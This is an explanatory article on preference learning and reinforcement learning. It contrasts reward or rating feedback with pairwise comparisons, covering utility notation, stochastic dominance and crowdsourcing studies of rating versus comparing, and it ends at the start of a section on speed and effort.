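# Preference learning and reinforcement learning: feedback on one option compared with pairwise ranking of two

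## What a reward tells a learner and what a comparison tells it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving rewards, which are numbers that score what it did. Preference learning, a neighbouring branch, uses records of what people or other judges preferred in the past to predict what they will prefer next. Much of its data consists of comparisons, such as a choice between two search results or two answers. Researchers began to combine the two fields around 2011, and the combination is now a standard way of training the language models behind chatbots.

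Preference learning and reinforcement learning both depend on someone or something judging options, which can be actions, whole runs of behaviour or a model's answers. A judgement of one option by itself, such as a reward, a star rating or a thumbs-up, is absolute feedback. A judgement of which of two options is better is relative feedback, or a pairwise comparison, and it carries different information from absolute feedback.

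### States, actions and returns

Take a robot that carries a cup of coffee from the kitchen counter to the table. It has four ways of doing it:

- **a**: in one hand, slowly
- **b**: in one hand, at full speed
- **c**: in both hands, slowly
- **d**: on a tray balanced on one arm

The state is the robot's situation, including where it stands, how full the cup is, and whether the floor is wet. The action is what the robot does in that state. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and the robot receives a reward. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

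A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Adding up the rewards along it gives the return:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each of two steps across the kitchen and gains 10 for setting down a full cup on the third step. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return.

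Rewards can arrive along the way, as these step penalties do, or only at the end, as in a game that is won or lost. A late reward makes it harder to tell which action was responsible. If the coffee is on the floor when the robot reaches the table, the cause may be the grip it chose at the counter. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes this as the temporal credit assignment problem, where the feedback generally evaluates the consequences of everything the agent has done so far.

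Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action. The value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew these values for the best possible policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

### Learning from one reward at a time

The mechanics are easiest to follow when there is a single decision. The robot picks one of the four ways, carries the cup, and receives one reward r. The value of way a is then simply the average reward that way a earns, and the robot can estimate it with the rule

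Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. A small step keeps one lucky or unlucky run from changing the estimate too much. Suppose all four estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and way a earns a reward of 7 each time.

| Trial | Way chosen | Reward | Q(a) | Q(b) | Q(c) | Q(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
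| 1 | a | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a | 7 | 5.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | a | 7 | 6.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On every trial, the estimate for a moves halfway from its current value to 7. The other three columns stay the same because the rule updates only the estimate for the action the robot took.

The table can't show whether 7 is a good reward. Suppose b would earn 4, c 9 and d 2. Then c is the best choice, but a robot that always picks the highest estimate will stay with a forever, since 3.5 already beats 0. To find c, it has to explore. One common rule is to pick the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability, say 10%. The robot then tries c on 2.5% of trials, so its first try comes after 40 trials on average. That try raises the estimate for c only to 4.5, and the estimate for a has reached 7 by then. A second try brings c to 6.75, and a third puts it ahead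 at 7.875. The robot therefore needs about 120 trials on average to learn that c is better than a, which a bystander might have told it at once.

Better settings shorten the wait. If the estimates start at 20, every reward lowers the estimate of the chosen action, so the robot tries all four actions in the first four trials. But whoever picked 20 had to know that it is high on this scale, and a single reward of 7 doesn't show what counts as high.

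Barto contrasts evaluative feedback with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies correct answers and the error shows the learner which way to change. Evaluative feedback "does not directly tell the learner what it should have done", so the learner has to try alternatives and compare the evaluations. A reinforcement learning agent therefore still makes comparisons, using numbers it collected one at a time.

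### Learning from "a was better than b"

Now suppose a person watches the robot carry the cup in way a and then in way b, and reports that a was better. This one judgement gives the robot information about both actions, which it can use to favour a over b without working out what either is worth.

A judgement that a is better than b doesn't show how good either one is or how far apart they are. Scores of 7 for a and 4 for b would fit the judgement, and so would 7 and 6.9, or −3 and −60. Way a may have delivered a full cup of coffee, or it may have spilled half of it where way b spilled it all.

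Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, under the statistical model most current systems use, pairwise data can identify only the differences between rewards, not their overall level. Adding 100 to every option's score would change none of the predicted comparisons. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) considers actions that vary smoothly, such as the robot's walking speed. Comparing two nearly equal speeds shows whether faster or slower is better, but not how steep the improvement is.

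Comparisons may be all the robot needs to choose among the four ways. If the judge is consistent, three judgements (c over a, a over b, b over d) put all four in order, and the robot can settle on c without ever receiving a number. The judge needs some basis for each comparison, which often, but not always, means that the robot has to carry out both options. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) observe in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that a human expert can also remark that, in a given situation, another action would have been better, including one the agent never tried. A reward for the action taken doesn't contain this information.

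### What preference learning is

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Preference Learning*, define the field as "inducing predictive preference models from empirical data". The learner starts with preferences for some items and must predict preferences for new items, or for the same items in a new context. The prediction is usually a ranking, and Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier sort ranking problems into three tasks.

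In **label ranking**, a learner predicts how to order a fixed set of labels for each case. For example, it might rank types of holiday apartment for a person based on their age and other characteristics, or rank learning algorithms by how well they should suit a new dataset. In the robot's problem, the labels are a, b, c and d, and the case is the current state. The right order on a wet floor may differ from the right order on a dry one, so the learner has to predict one of the 24 possible orders for each state.

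**Instance ranking** learns from graded examples. For example, reviewers have sorted past conference papers into reject, weak reject, weak accept and accept, and the learner must rank new papers from best to worst.

In **object ranking**, the learner sees that some objects ranked above others and must order a new set, without fixed labels or grades. Search engines are the standard example. When a user clicks on one result and skips those near it, the engine can record a preference for the clicked page. From many such records, it can learn to order the results of later queries.

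The grades in instance ranking are absolute feedback, since a reviewer can grade a paper without looking at any other. So preference learning is somewhat broader than learning from comparisons, though comparisons are its most characteristic data and the reason people contrast it with reinforcement learning.

### Feedback and learning method are separate choices

People who contrast preference learning with reinforcement learning usually mean that one uses comparisons as feedback and the other uses numerical rewards. How the agent improves its policy once it has the feedback is a separate question. The contrast causes much confusion because it sounds as if a designer must choose one method and give up the other.

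Language model training combines comparisons and rewards. In the standard procedure that Liu and colleagues describe, developers first train a model on good example answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a function that scores any answer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. People supply only comparisons, but the algorithm receives a number for each answer, as the cup-carrying robot does, and needs no information about where the number came from.

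Feedback and learning methods can be combined in other ways. Direct preference optimization, which Liu and colleagues also cover, trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) keeps reinforcement learning but drops the scalar reward. The agent still acts through long sequences of states, but a policy counts as optimal if no other policy beats it, on average, in pairwise comparison. Any ordinary reward function fits this scheme, because subtracting one reward from another gives a comparison. Some preferences can't be turned into rewards, however, because they are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and no set of scores can reproduce them. A shop that predicts which products a customer will like from other customers' star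 ratings uses absolute feedback without reinforcement learning.

The names of these methods are a poor guide to the kind of feedback used, so readers do better to check what the judges were asked. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011, for learning behaviour from qualitative judgements such as comparisons. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later as another name for the same idea, and now also covers ratings, corrections and comments in plain language. Many authors cite a 2017 paper as the origin of the newer term, but that paper uses the older one.

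### Why look beyond numerical rewards

Some tasks have a natural numerical measure of success. A lift controller can count the seconds that passengers wait, and a walking robot can measure the distance it covers. In such cases there is little reason to replace the numerical reward with anything else.

In many problems, the designer has to make up the numerical reward. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of football, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much. Chess annotators use symbols ranging from "!!" for an excellent move to "??" for a blunder, which rank moves by quality but don't give a percentage of games won. A made-up reward can also lead to behaviour its designer did not foresee. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

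The example that Fürnkranz and colleagues rely on most comes from medicine. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) simulated a chemotherapy trial in which 1,000 virtual patients received monthly doses for six months, and used reinforcement learning to find a good dosing policy. The rewards had to combine survival, side effects and tumour size, and they took five values (15, 5, 0, −5 and −60), with 15 for a cure and −60 for the patient's death. Zhao and colleagues explain that they set a high penalty for death because overall survival is the main outcome of interest in most late-stage trials, which justifies a large penalty but not the specific choice of 60.

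The exact figure matters because reinforcement learning adds rewards up and averages them. With a cure at 15 and a death at −60, and leaving the smaller rewards aside, one death offsets four cures. Suppose an invented aggressive treatment cures 50% of patients and kills 10%, for an average reward of 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, while a mild one cures 20% and kills 4%, for an average of 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. The aggressive treatment has the higher average. If the designer sets a death at −120 instead, the averages become −4.5 and −1.8, and the mild treatment ranks higher even though the outcomes for patients are the same.

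It is uncertain how much this affected the actual simulation. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the −60 "a rather arbitrary number" and report that the people who chose it had noticed that such numbers strongly influenced the results. Zhao et al. are more cautious, describing the effect of changing the rewards as unclear and a matter for further study.

A judge who only compares outcomes does not have to assign them numbers. The judge can simply say that a patient's survival is better than the same patient's death, and Fürnkranz and colleagues later reran the simulation with judgements of that kind. But ranking survival above death does not determine how much extra risk of dying is worth accepting for a better chance of a cure, and the choice between the two invented treatments depends entirely on that. A reward of −60 sets this trade-off arbitrarily, but without any such number it is left open,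 and some pairs of treatments may have no ranking.

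## Writing down absolute and relative preferences

Absolute and relative feedback each have their own notation, which makes it easier to see when one can replace the other.

### Scores and grades

The simplest form of absolute feedback is a utility function u, which gives better options higher numbers. For the coffee robot, u(a) = 7, u(b) = 4, u(c) = 9 and u(d) = 2. The action values Q(s, a) and returns R(τ) of reinforcement learning are utilities in this sense.

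A judge can also sort options into ordered classes without using numbers, as chess annotators do with six marks for moves. From worst to best, these are ?? (blunder), ? (bad), ?! (dubious), !? (interesting), ! (good) and !! (excellent). In a game that Fürnkranz and colleagues reproduce, Black makes a move marked "?". The annotator marks one alternative "?!" and another "??", which puts the three moves in order.

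Annotators also mark positions, on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, with an extra symbol for "unclear". They use position marks to evaluate the moves that led to the position, and move marks to evaluate what is likely to follow. An excellent move may be the only way to avoid immediate defeat and still leave the player badly placed, while a player who overlooks a checkmate has made a bad move but may still be winning. Move marks can therefore be used to compare only moves in the same position, because a "!" in one position and a "?" in another don't show which game is going better.

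### Better, equal or not comparable

Relative feedback starts from one relation, a ≽ b, which means that a is at least as good as b. The other relations follow from it.

| Written | Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b | a is strictly better than b | a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not |
| a ∼ b | a and b are equally good | a ≽ b and b ≽ a both hold |
| a ⊥ b | a and b are not comparable | neither a ≽ b nor b ≽ a holds |

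Two options are often incomparable when one is better on one aim and worse on another. Suppose the robot's owner cares about both spilled coffee and waiting time, and the four ways of carrying the cup turn out like this:

| Way | Coffee left in the cup | Time |
|---|---|---|
| a (one hand, slowly) | 90% | 20 s |
| b (one hand, full speed) | 70% | 10 s |
| c (both hands, slowly) | 100% | 20 s |
| d (tray) | 60% | 25 s |

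Here c ≻ a, because c saves more coffee in the same time, and a, b and c all beat d on both aims. Option b is faster than a and c but spills more than either. If the owner has no view on how many seconds a mouthful of coffee is worth, then b ⊥ a and b ⊥ c.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single utility with a list of utilities, one for each aim, such as speed and safety in autonomous driving. One option is clearly better only if it does better on every aim. Researchers commonly discard pairs that a judge can't rank. Drago and colleagues argue that this wastes information, since an undecided answer can show where the aims conflict. An undecided answer can also result from an ambiguous question or missing data, and their method does not deal with those causes.

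A judge who won't choose between two options, a and b, may think them equally good or find them incomparable. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes telling these cases apart by improving one option slightly and asking again. If a and b were equal, a slight improvement to a should tip the choice towards it. If the judge still can't choose, the two were incomparable. The test is controversial because it assumes that the judge values the improvement.

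Not all papers distinguish equal pairs from incomparable ones. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) uses ∼ for both, whenever neither option is preferred.

### Total and partial orders

A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of options, at least one is as good as the other. It is transitive if a ≽ b and b ≽ c imply a ≽ c. A relation with both properties is a total order, which ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. A transitive relation that leaves some pairs incomparable is a partial order. Mathematicians use "preorder" for the versions that allow ties. The owner's preferences above form a partial order. The bystander who ranked c over a, a over b and b over d gave a total order of the same four ways.

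A utility function can exactly reproduce pairwise preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015).

Completeness is the easier one to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that some gaps in a person's preferences come from a lack of knowledge or thought, and further reflection would fill them. Other gaps may be permanent. For example, a person may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda. Showing a judge a longer video of the robot could help fill the first kind of gap, but probably not the second. Some gaps are also harmless, since someone who knows which of five options is best can choose it without ranking the other four.

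Transitivity can fail when small differences add up. The same encyclopedia entry describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker who dislikes sugar can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and calls each pair equal, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. "Equal" in a dataset may therefore mean only that the judge noticed no difference.

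Transitivity can also fail when a dataset pools several judges. Suppose one judge ranks three options a > b > c, another b > c > a, and a third c > a > b. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on training language models, cites this kind of pooling as one reason a single reward model can't always fit human preferences.

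### Adding the situation, the ranking and the odds

The notation a ≻ₛ b means that action a is better than action b in the state s given by the subscript. Label ranking replaces the state with an input x, so yᵢ ≻ₓ yⱼ means that label yᵢ suits input x better than label yⱼ does.

A full ranking of k labels is a permutation, one of the k! ways to arrange them. Suppose the right order on a wet floor is c, a, d, b. We can store this ranking as the list (2, 4, 1, 3), which gives the positions of a, b, c and d in turn. The number of possible rankings grows quickly with k, and ten labels allow more than 3.6 million.

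Judges make mistakes and disagree, so many methods work with probabilities:

M[a, b] = Pr(a ≻ b)

If 8 out of 10 people prefer a to b, the estimate of M[a, b] is 0.8. When judges must pick one of the two, M[b, a] is 1 − M[a, b], or 0.2 here. Wirth and colleagues note that this common simplification excludes incomparable pairs. If judges may also answer "equal" or "can't say", the two entries add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of those answers.

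An entry of 0.8 can occur even when a is only slightly better than b, for example if eight out of ten people slightly prefer a. We can read a probability as a strength of preference only if we assume that larger differences in utility produce more reliable choices. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this assumption, and the link function σ expresses it in a formula.

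### What converts into what

Suppose a judge rates three of a chatbot's answers 8, 6 and 3. The ratings yield three comparisons: the first answer beats the other two, and the second beats the third. But the comparisons don't determine the ratings, because they fit 100, 2 and 1 just as well. Similarly, Wirth and colleagues observe that a researcher can derive comparisons from grades but can't recover the grades from comparisons. For example, knowing that one chess move is better than another doesn't show whether either deserves a "!", the mark for a good move.

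Other kinds of data can also be written as comparisons. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's introduction to preference learning shows that ordinary classification is a special case of label ranking. If someone labels a photo "cat" when the options are cat, dog, fox and horse, then "cat" ranks above each of the other three labels. The label doesn't show whether "fox" would have been a better guess than "horse".

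| Data on k options | Strict comparisons it yields | With k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all different | k(k − 1)/2 | 6 |
| A complete ranking without ties | k(k − 1)/2 | 6 |
| One correct label | k − 1 | 3 |
| m acceptable labels, the rest unacceptable | m(k − m) | 4 if m = 2 |

Ratings record the sizes of the gaps between options, which rankings and pairwise comparisons do not. A ranking of k options is equivalent to its pairwise comparisons. If the judge's preferences are transitive, the k − 1 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking are enough, because the others follow from them.

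If two moves both have a "!", it is safer to record no comparison than to write ∼, since one good move can be better than another. Converting ratings into comparisons assumes that the ratings use the same scale. If one person gives the first answer an 8 and another person gives the second answer a 6, it doesn't follow that either of them prefers the first. Utilities have no common unit across people without further assumptions.

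### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The ratings 8, 6, 3 and 100, 2, 1 contain the same ordinal information, which is only the order of the options. Applying any strictly increasing function to the ratings preserves this order. For example, squaring the first set gives 64, 36, 9.

Cardinal information includes the relative sizes of the differences. Only a positive scaling and a shift leave it unchanged:

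u′ = m·u + n, with m > 0

Multiplying the ratings 8, 6 and 3 by m = 10 and adding n = 5 gives 85, 65 and 35. The gaps grow from 2 and 3 to 20 and 30, but their ratio is still 2 to 3. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The ratings 100, 2 and 1 have gaps of 98 and 1, so they form a different cardinal scale.

The distinction matters once we average utilities. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory compares a 50:50 chance of utilities 2 and 4 with a 50:50 chance of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the utilities are only ordinal, we can replace the 5 with a 10, because the order of the four outcomes stays the same. The second gamble then averages 5 and looks better. For the same reason, the ranking of the two invented chemotherapy treatments depended on the penalty for death. A larger penalty keeps the order of outcomes but changes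 the ratio of the gaps between them.

One can obtain cardinal utilities from a judge by asking about gambles. The encyclopedia entry describes a method due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method considers a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and finds the chance of Cardiff that makes the gamble exactly as good to that person as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4 and the person values gambles by their average utility, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The person is still comparing two options, but one of them is a gamble.

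In reinforcement learning, the permitted shift applies to the return of a whole trajectory, not to the reward for each step. Suppose rewards are undiscounted, and the robot loses 1 point on each step before the last and gains 10 on the last. A three-step trip then earns 8 and a five-step trip earns 6. Adding 2 points to every step's reward changes the returns to 14 and 16, so the longer trip now has the higher return.

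### From trajectories to policies

A judge compares trajectories, but the agent has to choose a policy, and the same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs. Comparing two policies therefore means comparing two probability distributions over trajectories. Standard reinforcement learning does this by giving each trajectory a return and comparing the average return under each policy, which requires the returns to be cardinal numbers.

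Fürnkranz and colleagues instead use stochastic dominance, which needs only an order. When the trajectories are totally ordered, one policy dominates another if, for every trajectory, it is at least as likely as the other to produce that trajectory or a better one. The rule is appealing because its result does not depend on any choice of numbers. Meir (2016), in *Random Tie-breaking with Stochastic Dominance*, states the known result that one gamble dominates another exactly when it is preferred under every cardinal scale that agrees with the order.

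The drawback is that many pairs of policies have no ranking, even if the judge can rank every outcome. In the chemotherapy example, neither treatment dominates the other, because the aggressive one has the higher probability of a cure (50% against 20%) but the mild one has the higher probability of survival or better (96% against 90%).

Resolving such a case does not always require a full reward function. In this example, the mild treatment has the higher average whenever the step from survival down to death is more than five times as large as the step from survival up to a cure. A doctor who is sure of that can choose the mild treatment without choosing between −60 and −120. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) develops a general form of this approach, which combines an order of the options with partial information about the differences between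 them.

When some trajectories are incomparable, "that trajectory or a better one" still makes sense, but it covers only the trajectories known to be at least as good. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate this with four trajectories. D is better than B and C, which are both better than A but incomparable with each other (B ⊥ C). One policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities P = (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5), and another with P′ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1).

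| At least as good as | Trajectories included | Probability under P | Probability under P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| B | B, D | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | C, D | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

B's row leaves out C and C's row leaves out B because neither is known to be at least as good as the other. P is at least as high as P′ in every row and higher in three, so the first policy dominates the second without the judge having to choose between B and C.

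With a partial order, however, checking only these rows can mislead. Suppose one policy produces A half the time and D half the time, and another produces B half the time and C half the time. The first policy has probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in the four rows, and the second has 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first therefore dominates by this test, although it produces the worst trajectory, A, half the time and the second never does. If the utilities of A, B, C and D were 0, 9, 9 and 10, the first policy would average 5 and the second 9.

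The missing set to check is {B, C, D}, meaning "anything better than A". The first policy reaches it with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) shows that a distribution does at least as well under every increasing utility function exactly when it gives at least as much probability to every upper set. An upper set is one that contains, for each of its members, every option at least as good as that member. The proof also works for partial orders. In the example with P and P′, the extra set has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so the first policy passes the stricter test too. Fürnkranz and colleagues present their shorter list of sets as one reasonable choice, but a guarantee for every utility function requires checking all the upper sets.

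Another way to avoid numbers is to run both policies and prefer the one whose trajectory wins more often. This usually gives an answer where dominance gives none, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, warns that it can produce cycles. They can arise even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Number nine trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and let each of three policies produce three of them with equal probability:

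- **π₁**: 2, 4 or 9
- **π₂**: 1, 6 or 8
- **π₃**: 3, 5 or 7

Then π₁ beats π₂, π₂ beats π₃, and π₃ beats π₁, each in five of the nine possible pairings, so none of the three is best. Stochastic dominance avoids this cycle by leaving all three pairs unranked.

### From policies to a ranking of actions

Dominance gives only a partial order of policies, so there may be no single best one. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy is strictly better, so several policies can be optimal without being equally good. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy chooses it there.

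One way to rank the remaining actions is to set the optimal policies aside, find the policies that are unbeaten among the rest, and call the actions those policies choose second-best. Repeating this sorts all the actions into levels and produces a Pareto ranking.

The robot has only one decision to make, so each way of carrying the cup is a policy. If the outcomes are always those in the table of coffee and times, nothing beats b or c, so both are optimal and go on the first level of the ranking of actions. With these two removed, nothing beats a, so a goes on the second level and d comes last.

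The ranking is usable, but it contains more than the owner said. It puts b above a, although the owner considered them incomparable, and it puts b and c together at the top level, although they are not equally good. An agent that follows the ranking can safely avoid a and d, since c is better than both. To choose between b and c, the agent needs either another judgement from the owner or a rule for breaking ties.

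## Choosing whether to ask for ratings or comparisons

A robot's owner can be asked to rate one behavior ("How good was that, from 1 to 10?") or to compare two ("Which of those two was better?"). The right question depends on how often judges answer each one wrongly, how long they take, whether they all use the rating scale in the same way, and how much the robot learns from one answer.

### The argument that ratings must be better

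A simple argument for always collecting ratings is that a researcher can convert them into comparisons but not the reverse. The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, similarly states that processing a dataset can't add information about what the data measured. Ratings therefore seem to provide everything that comparisons would, and more.

The data processing inequality implies that comparisons a researcher computes from ratings can't contain more information than the ratings themselves. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, explain that the inequality doesn't apply to comparisons a judge makes directly. People who see two things side by side don't seem to score each one and then subtract, so asking for ratings and asking for comparisons can produce different errors.

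Suppose one circle fills 30% of its box and another fills 34%. A judge estimates each area separately, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The errors of the two estimates combine, so the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the judge puts the circles in the wrong order 39% of the time. If the same judge sees both circles at once and can estimate the difference with a standard deviation of only 4 points, the order is wrong 16% of the time. The direct comparison is therefore better data for ordering the circles, even though the ratings look more detailed.

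### Seven crowdsourcing experiments

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested whether real judges behave like this. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly assigned the 100 workers in each task to give either numbers or comparisons. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

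| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
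| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in six of the seven tasks. The gap is large for circles and piano notes, where people judge something they can see or hear, and is 4 points or less in the other four. Ratings had the lower error rate for tag-lines, but it is hard to conclude much from this. Tag-lines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with one another, and some of that disagreement may be a matter of taste. In the 2014 paper, Shah and colleagues had reported different figures for several tasks, including a slightly lower error rate for comparisons on tag-lines (29% against 31%).

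In every task, workers finished the comparison version sooner. But that version presented the same questions in pairs, so workers had half as many answers to give wherever one comparison replaced two ratings. The whole-task times therefore don't show that a single comparison is quicker than a single rating.

A designer usually wants a score for each item based on several people's answers. Shah and colleagues therefore drew five workers at random from each group and fitted scores to their answers, repeating this 100 times for the three tasks where it was possible. They measured the squared error of the scores and a rank correlation (Kendall's tau), which is 1 if the estimated order matches the true one and 0 if the two are unrelated.

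| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

In the spelling task, where the raw error rates were closest, ratings had a slightly lower squared error, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and comparisons still gave the better order. The squared errors also make comparisons look a little better than they should, because comparisons alone can't provide a scale and the researchers supplied one. They fixed the largest true value at 1 and gave the fitting method that limit.

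### Why the choice depends on noise

The crowdsourcing results do not show whether the better format would change with more items or more answers. Shah and colleagues answer this question with a statistical model. In the model, each option a has a true quality u(a). A rating equals u(a) plus a random error with variance v₁. In a comparison, the judge prefers a to b if u(a) − u(b) plus a random error with variance v₂ is positive. Their analysis also covers the closely related Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models.

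Suppose judges give n answers, spread evenly over d options or over all the pairs of them. If n is large enough, the best achievable squared error per option, in the worst case, is

- v₁ · d/n for ratings
- between k₁ · v₂ · d/n and k₂ · v₂ · d/n for comparisons

The multipliers k₁ and k₂ depend on the noise in the comparisons and on how far apart the qualities can be, but not on d or n.

The formula for ratings is the usual squared error of an average. If 10 options receive 100 ratings, each option gets 10, and with v₁ = 4 the squared error is 4/10 = 0.4. Doubling the number of ratings halves this to 0.2, and doubling the number of comparisons also halves both limits on the comparison error. Since d/n is a factor in the ratings error and in both limits, it cancels when we compare the formats. Comparisons are better if k₂ · v₂ < v₁, and ratings are better if k₁ · v₂ > v₁.

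Comparisons can be about as informative as numerical ratings because judges' answers are noisy. If a beats b in 60% of comparisons, the percentage roughly indicates how far apart they are, whereas a perfectly reliable judge would choose a every time, whether the gap was large or small. The model also needs a limit on the gaps, because it takes a great many comparisons to distinguish an option that wins 999 times in 1,000 from one that wins 9,999 times in 10,000.

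In many real cases, the formula can't determine which format is better. The 2014 paper gives explicit constants, under which k₁ is never above 0.0002 and k₂ is never below 80. Comparisons are then guaranteed to be better only if the variance of the ratings is more than 80 times that of the comparisons, and the theorem is inconclusive over a huge range. The formula is still useful because it doesn't depend on the number of options or answers. Shah and colleagues recommend a small pilot that collects both kinds of feedback on a few items with known answers and measures the noise in each. If the model is roughly right, the format that does better in the pilot should also do better at full scale.

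### When judges use different scales

The model also assumes, wrongly, that all raters use the scale in the same way. One reviewer may give every paper at least 6 out of 10, while another may never give more than 4. Many researchers conclude that only the order of each reviewer's scores is worth keeping. If they are right, it would be simpler to ask for the order.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores can be more useful than rankings alone, even when reviewers use arbitrary scales. In their example, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer gives better papers higher scores, but may otherwise use any scale. Neither reviewer sees both papers, so rankings contain no information, and a choice based on them is a guess that is right half the time. Always choosing the paper with the higher score isn't guaranteed to do better,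 because one reviewer's scores may always be above the other's, in which case the result depends only on who reviewed which paper.

Their solution is to choose the higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores, for example

P(choose the higher score) = ½ (1 + g/(1 + g))

where g is the gap. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 9 and the worse one 8, while a strict reviewer would give them 4 and 2.

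| Who gets the better paper | Scores (better, worse) | Gap | Chance of choosing the better paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 9, 2 | 7 | 93.75% |
| Strict reviewer | 4, 8 | 4 | 10% |

The two cases are equally likely, so the rule succeeds 51.9% of the time, slightly more often than guessing. It beats guessing whatever the two scales are, because it gives more weight to wider gaps between the scores. Each reviewer gives a paper a higher score if it is the better of the two, so the gap is wider when the higher-scored paper is the better one. Wang and Shah extend the idea to many reviewers and to full rankings. For rankings, each reviewer scores two papers, and Wang and Shah's method beats every method that uses only the order of the scores, provided that all true rankings are equally likely beforehand.

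The theorem shows that badly calibrated scores still contain information that rankings lack, but it is a weaker argument for collecting ratings than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the random rule loses accuracy if both reviewers happen to be perfectly calibrated. Trusting the higher score is then always right, while in a simulation the random rule removed only about a quarter of the errors that guessing would make. Second, and more importantly, the main result assumes that a reviewer's scores always agree with the order that reviewer would give. Wang and Shah say that this may not hold in quick crowdsourced tasks, and that they have slower work in mind, such as peer review. The Mechanical Turk tasks are the kind they exclude, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

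### Speed and effort

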